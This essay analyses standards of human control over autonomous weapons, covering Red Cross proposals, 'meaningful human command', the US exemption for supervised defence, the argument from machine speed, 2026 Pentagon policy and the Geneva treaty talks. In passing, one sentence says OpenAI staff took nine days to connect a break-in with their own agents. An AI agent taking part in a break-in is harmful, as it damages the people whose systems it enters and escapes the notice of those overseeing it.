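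Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase *meaningful human control* when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted that control to cover "individual attacks". Wood (2026) traces the phrase's history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* and complains that Moyes and his organisation barely explained what such control would involve.

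*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that existing definitions share: operators have enough training to make informed decisions; they can intervene, with enough time to understand the situation first; the weapon is predictable and reliable; and somebody is accountable for it throughout its life. Armed forces can do most of this work before or after an attack. Only the ability to intervene requires something of the operator during an attack, and speed threatens that ability.

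Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's philosophical account of human control doesn't necessarily require an operator. As Wood summarises it, a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understood what was at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think autonomous weapons fail the first condition because they can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires.

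The expert group in Geneva has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too political. The new phrase sounds like a compromise with the American standard, and it does not specify how much control a given context requires.

The International Committee of the Red Cross avoids much of this vagueness by classifying weapons rather than defining control. According to A News, it wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, it also asks for effective human supervision of the remaining weapons, with the ability to intervene and switch them off in time.

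Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control as the goal with *meaningful human command*. They borrow the idea from mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A machine would have the same freedom within the commander's intent, without anyone having to approve its individual attacks.

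Applied to three weapons, the standards give different answers:

| Standard | Phalanx firing at missiles in automatic mode | Harpy hunting radars alone | A drone that picks out soldiers by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | Yes, without senior review | Yes, with senior approval | Yes, with senior approval |
| Control over each individual attack | Only if the sailor has time to judge each missile | No | No |
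| Red Cross proposals | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits, if its effects are predictable | No |
| Meaningful human command | Yes, within the commander's intent | Yes, within the commander's intent | Yes, within the commander's intent |

Every "yes" also assumes that the particular attack is lawful.

The comparison with mission command has a weakness that Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They reproduce an assessment that the principles of risk acceptance and competence apply to machines, mutual trust doesn't, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part. Mission command works because subordinates understand much that their orders leave out. A lieutenant with orders to stop all traffic on a bridge will probably let an ambulance through without asking. A machine will do so only if somebody anticipated the ambulance or the software happens to generalise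 correctly. The lieutenant also knows that a court may try anyone who carries out a plainly unlawful order.

### The exemption for supervised defence

American policy gives live supervision the most weight when it exempts some weapons from senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt if they attack only military equipment and supplies (*materiel*), either to defend crewed platforms and bases from sudden or massed attack or to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Officials must document that the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding.

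Materiel can include equipment with people in it, however, such as the Tornado jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The Department of Defense relies on its dictionary of military terms to define "materiel", and nothing in the exemption restricts it to uncrewed objects. A supervised weapon that fires at enemy aircraft can qualify for the exemption, even though it will kill pilots when it works and may kill passengers by mistake.

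The part of the exemption that covers uncrewed vehicles is looser still, because it doesn't mention sudden or massed attacks. A gun defending an uncrewed boat could qualify even if it fired at a slow vessel that took ten minutes to approach. The boat would have no crew to protect, and the operator would have plenty of time to approve the shot, so veto mode is hard to justify.

The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers the attacks that leave a supervisor the least time, so the operator may be unable to prevent the first shot. The department could reply that a first shot at a real missile isn't the "unacceptable" damage a supervisor must be able to prevent, and that the operator can still stop the gun before it turns to something else. That is a reasonable defence of Phalanx on the open sea, but the protection there comes mainly from what the gun is likely to hit, and only a small part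 of it comes from the supervisor.

### The argument from speed

Critics of machine-speed weapons can put their case as follows:

1. A person controls an attack only if they can understand it and change its outcome while it is under way.
2. When a weapon works at machine speed, its operator can't do this.
3. The operator's supervision is therefore nominal.
4. It is wrong to use a weapon that is under only nominal human control.
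5. Therefore it is wrong to use weapons that work at machine speed.

The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the first, second or fourth step. The campaign group Human Rights Watch took a position close to the first step in 2016, when it said, as quoted by Wood, that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

Many supporters of autonomous weapons accept the second step. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control cancels out the advantage of speed, and that an enemy can jam the link it depends on. They conclude that people should command such machines without controlling them directly. Campaigners conclude that armed forces shouldn't use them, and better measurements of reaction times won't settle that disagreement.

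### Can people exercise control before launch?

The most important objection to the first step is that people can control an attack by planning it. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made an early version of this argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). Wood develops it for weapons that nobody can override after launch.

Wood's main example is a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the office temperature, even though the device turns the heating on and off by itself. Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels, learns from experience, and accepts new settings only early in the morning. The owner wears a thick sweater the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room, and the colleague may fall ill. Wood argues that the owner was in control throughout but forgot about the colleague.

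The military equivalent is a drone that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration, but can't tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its crew can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are at home. Wood borrows a distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, the policy loop is what matters for control.

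Wood also argues that the first step would rule out far too much. If control had to last until the moment of impact, ordinary artillery would not be under human control, because nobody can call back a shell and the people who fire it don't know exactly what will be there when it lands. The same is true of fire-and-forget missiles. A weapon that scatters several warheads might count as making several individual attacks, although the law of war can treat a larger combined effort as one attack.

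These examples refute the first step as stated. A gun crew that checks a target and then fires a shell with a 30-second flight time has controlled the attack in any useful sense. But the examples don't show that planning is enough for a weapon that searches for its target. Wind may push a shell some distance from where its crew aimed, but a recognition error can send a drone to a different object in a different village.

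Planning also becomes less effective as the search area grows, as the rocket launcher example showed, and a single wrong assumption can make it fail. For example, most farmers may work late at harvest time, and the crew's rule about flying at night would then not protect them.

Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the distance and time between a weapon's release and its impact, and that responsible use needs narrow limits on both. He also excludes weapons that continue to learn during use. These conditions put his position closer to the Red Cross's restrictions than his criticism of campaigners suggests.

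Wood's concept of control is very broad. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun, and exercises it negligently and criminally. If so, we learn little about whether anyone should have used a weapon by establishing that it was under meaningful human control. We also need to know whether the people who launched it could foresee what it would attack, and whether their reasons for launching it still held when it struck.

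Wood assumes that the people who set the limits act in good faith, because no rule would restrain anyone else. Most of the danger comes from people who act in good faith and still go wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted in good faith with badly chosen criteria, and a commander under pressure may honestly believe that a larger search area is necessary. A rule that fixes a maximum area in advance can restrain that commander, though it would not stop one who ignored rules.

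The first step should therefore be reworded to require that someone understand the particular attack well enough to judge it, and that the judgment still hold at impact. A crew can meet this condition before launch if it knows the target and little can change during the flight, but often can't if the weapon has yet to find its target.

### An operator who can stop only the next attack

The second step is also too strong, because an operator who is too slow to stop one attack may still stop later ones. Suppose a faulty program attacks a wrong target every five seconds, and the operator needs 20 seconds to notice the fault and switch the weapon off. About four wrong attacks go ahead. If the weapon had enough ammunition for 50, the operator's supervision was more than nominal, because it prevented about 46 wrong attacks.

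This works best when the fault is obvious, such as a gun firing at empty sky. If an error looks like a success, the operator may have no reason to intervene. The crew of the Vincennes at first believed they had destroyed an Iranian fighter, and OpenAI's staff took nine days to connect a break-in with their own agents. Even a quick operator cannot protect the people in the first four targets, and control that begins with the second attack is not worth much when one target may be an airliner.

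Engineers or commanders also choose some of the speed. In those cases, the operator's inability to keep up is a reason to slow the weapon down, which is a much smaller demand than giving it up. The argument's second step holds best for a fast missile at close range, but that is also the case in which people are least willing to accept the conclusion.

### Missile defence and human error

Wood calls the strict version of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise". It would prohibit weapons that hunt for targets, but also anti-missile guns and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets, which often have to fire too quickly for an operator to be involved. Like Sharkey's rejection of veto mode, it would stop a ship from using its gun automatically during a missile attack, and few people would tell the crew to die for that principle.

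Critics can answer by adding an exception. An object that flies at a ship at 900 metres a second is almost certainly a weapon, nobody is inside it, and waiting may kill the crew. Those facts justify automatic fire better than the presence of a sailor with a stop button does. But critics who add this exception must give up the general form of the fourth step, that machine-speed attacks are wrong simply because nobody controls each one. They have to claim instead that such attacks are wrong when there is real doubt about the target, or when waiting would risk little.

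A second objection to the fourth step is that human control doesn't prevent terrible mistakes. Two American pilots flew past the Black Hawks over Iraq, looked at them, and shot them down. If a machine made fewer errors than people do, insisting on human control could kill more people than it saved.

That objection would be strong if somebody had shown that a machine does better in the same conditions, with the same tired crews, damaged vehicles and deceptive enemy. The number of attacks matters too. Suppose people choose a wrong target in 3% of attacks and a machine does in 1%. If people make 100 attacks a day and the machine makes 1,000, the machine hits ten wrong targets a day and the people hit three.

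This is a realistic possibility. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October that AI lets forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Carrying out 1,000 attacks might end the war sooner, as a defender of the machine could argue, but that is a claim about strategy, which a lower error rate doesn't establish.

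### Why attacks on people are different

The argument for Phalanx depends on facts about missiles that aren't true of people. Unlike a missile, a soldier can surrender, and the law of war then forbids anyone to attack him. It also protects a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while he takes part and regains it afterwards. In each case, the same person in the same clothes goes from lawful target to protected person, or back, within seconds.

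Before launch, a crew can set limits, such as a small search area and a ten-minute flight, that reduce the number of civilians a drone will encounter. These limits can't account for surrender, because a soldier can surrender anywhere in that area at any time during the flight, and somebody or something has to recognise the surrender when it happens.

When a drone comes close enough to pick out one soldier with its camera, an operator watching the picture could see him raise his hands and call off the attack. Sending the drone with nobody watching gives up the chance to spare him. Artillery also kills soldiers who were about to surrender, and the law permits it, but a gun crew ten kilometres away has no chance to see raised hands.

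Engineers might teach the software to recognise surrender. It would have to identify people who drop their weapons, wave a shirt or crawl out of a trench, and detect enemies who fake these signals to get closer. If tests showed that it did so at least as well as trained soldiers, the practical case for a human operator would be much weaker, but a moral case would remain. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and Geiss reports that the UN describes machines killing people as a "moral red line". On this view, one person's death should depend on another person's decision. That decision has to involve more than pressing a button, because the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male also made one.

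The argument for machine speed is also weaker against human attackers, because people move slowly. A soldier who runs at 5 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover 200 metres, far longer than the seven-second window for a fast missile. One operator who needs 8 seconds per person could not judge a hundred attackers individually in time, but an officer can see that a particular group is assaulting the position and select the group. The hardest case is a soldier who stands up with a rocket launcher and needs only a few seconds to fire. Even then, a defensive system can aim at the rocket and leave the soldier to human defenders.

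A rule about attacks on people also has to cover people near the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target there. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use image recognition, and they believe the target was propane tanks.

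If that account is right, the drone aimed at an object, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might not have covered it. It's also doubtful that the software made the decisive mistake, because a person chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, where anyone would expect to find civilians. An operator watching live video might have seen them and turned the drone away, or might have gone ahead. The strike is therefore better evidence that software now selects targets in war than that software caused these deaths.

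The argument from speed still supports a narrower rule than the one originally proposed. When a weapon attacks people, or objects likely to have people in or near them, a person should judge that particular attack with enough time and information to refuse it. Defences against missiles, rockets and shells can fire automatically within limits. Most objections to the original argument don't apply to this rule, but a force that expects heavy jamming would still oppose it, because it couldn't use some weapons whenever jamming cut its links to them.

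### American policy in 2026

Official American thinking has been moving towards less human involvement. In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, its revised targeting doctrine, which foresees AI initiating actions while a human monitors them. This would roughly be a shift from approval mode to veto mode. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document also says that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

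These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they don't authorise any weapon. The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any. The most recent public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check how the whole text balances speed against caution.

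The guidelines might have come from the update to the autonomous weapons directive. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the president ordered this update on 5 June. No new version had become public by early December. The department may have missed its September deadline or issued a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

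The order gives some indication of what an update might contain. The White House wants AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The definition includes no time limit, so either stopping a wrong attack or correcting the weapon's software the next day could arguably satisfy it.

The order also affects who can set limits. Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, had argued that the technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The White House has now told the Pentagon to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or change it without the government's approval. There is good reason for this, since a supplier shouldn't be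 able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, but it means the government itself will have to set the limits on such weapons.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safes that permit manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

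Applied strictly, those requirements would rule out an autonomous weapon that nobody can contact after launch, which the 2023 directive allows. The committee probably didn't intend this, because the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The requirements as reported also concern the means of intervening and set no minimum time for using them, so a stop button that nobody could press soon enough might comply.

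Two other provisions could be more useful. A database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would begin to cover what accident reports leave out. The draft would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the checking, and this year's budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds.

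None of this binds the department unless Congress passes it. In October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it was unclear whether the final act would include another part of the committee's draft, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. It is also uncertain whether the act will include the rules on human judgment.

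Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, without waiting for Congress to legislate. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't legislate. The National Law Review reports that the Army also plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and other robotic systems by the 2028 fiscal year. These plans don't establish how much human judgment the weapons will need, but they mean officials may have to decide within about a year.

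### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. They had agreed in September on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India. Their expert group had also written "elements for an instrument". Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol and allow one year for them.

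The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. She also acknowledged that Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

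Both reactions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, states have agreed for the first time to work out an instrument. But they have postponed the question that divided them most, and the convention decides by consensus, so one government can still block a binding result in 2028.

### For and against a binding treaty

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly argued for a treaty. They warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms, and violations for which nobody would be held accountable. They also argued that states should act before armed forces come to depend on these weapons. The American timetable supports acting early, since the new command should be operating a year before the expert group's mandate ends.

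The accountability argument is less secure. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, so somebody is responsible. That is true of the decision to launch, but it doesn't settle whether a court could convict a commander who followed approved procedures, used a tested weapon and had no reason to expect the error. The inquiry into the lost Tornado found that the battery's crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, and a more autonomous battery would have left even fewer people to question. A treaty that required someone to judge particular attacks would at least make clear who had decided on each one.

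Opponents of a binding treaty, who have included Russia and the United States, answer that the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. They are right, but the law is much less clear about how much checking a person must do before a machine attacks. Sari and the Red Cross interpret the duty to verify targets differently, and an agreed text could settle which interpretation applies.

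Another argument against fixed rules is that they are inflexible. A requirement that suits a drone over a town could be absurd for a ship under missile attack, and American officials have defended their vague standard on these grounds. This is a good objection to a single rule for all weapons, but a weaker one to the Red Cross's proposal, which treats weapons differently according to what they attack and how predictable they are.

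Governments also fear that their enemies would cheat. The White House accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and a state that believes this won't want to give up speed. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. The records that the Senate committee wants would help investigators after an attack only if the state concerned kept them honestly and handed them over.

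These are good reasons to expect imperfect compliance but weaker reasons to have no treaty, since states have accepted other limits on weapons without inspections. The same convention has banned blinding lasers since the 1990s without inspectors to enforce the ban. But blinding lasers were never as useful as autonomous drones might be, so that ban doesn't show that major powers would obey one that required them to give up a significant military advantage.

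In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. If the talks in Geneva fail, those states could write a treaty elsewhere without waiting for consensus. It would bind only the countries that joined, and the ones with the largest autonomous weapons programmes might stay out. Supporters would gain stronger rules and an agreed standard for criticising countries that didn't join. In Geneva, they may have to accept weaker rules to keep the major military powers in the talks.
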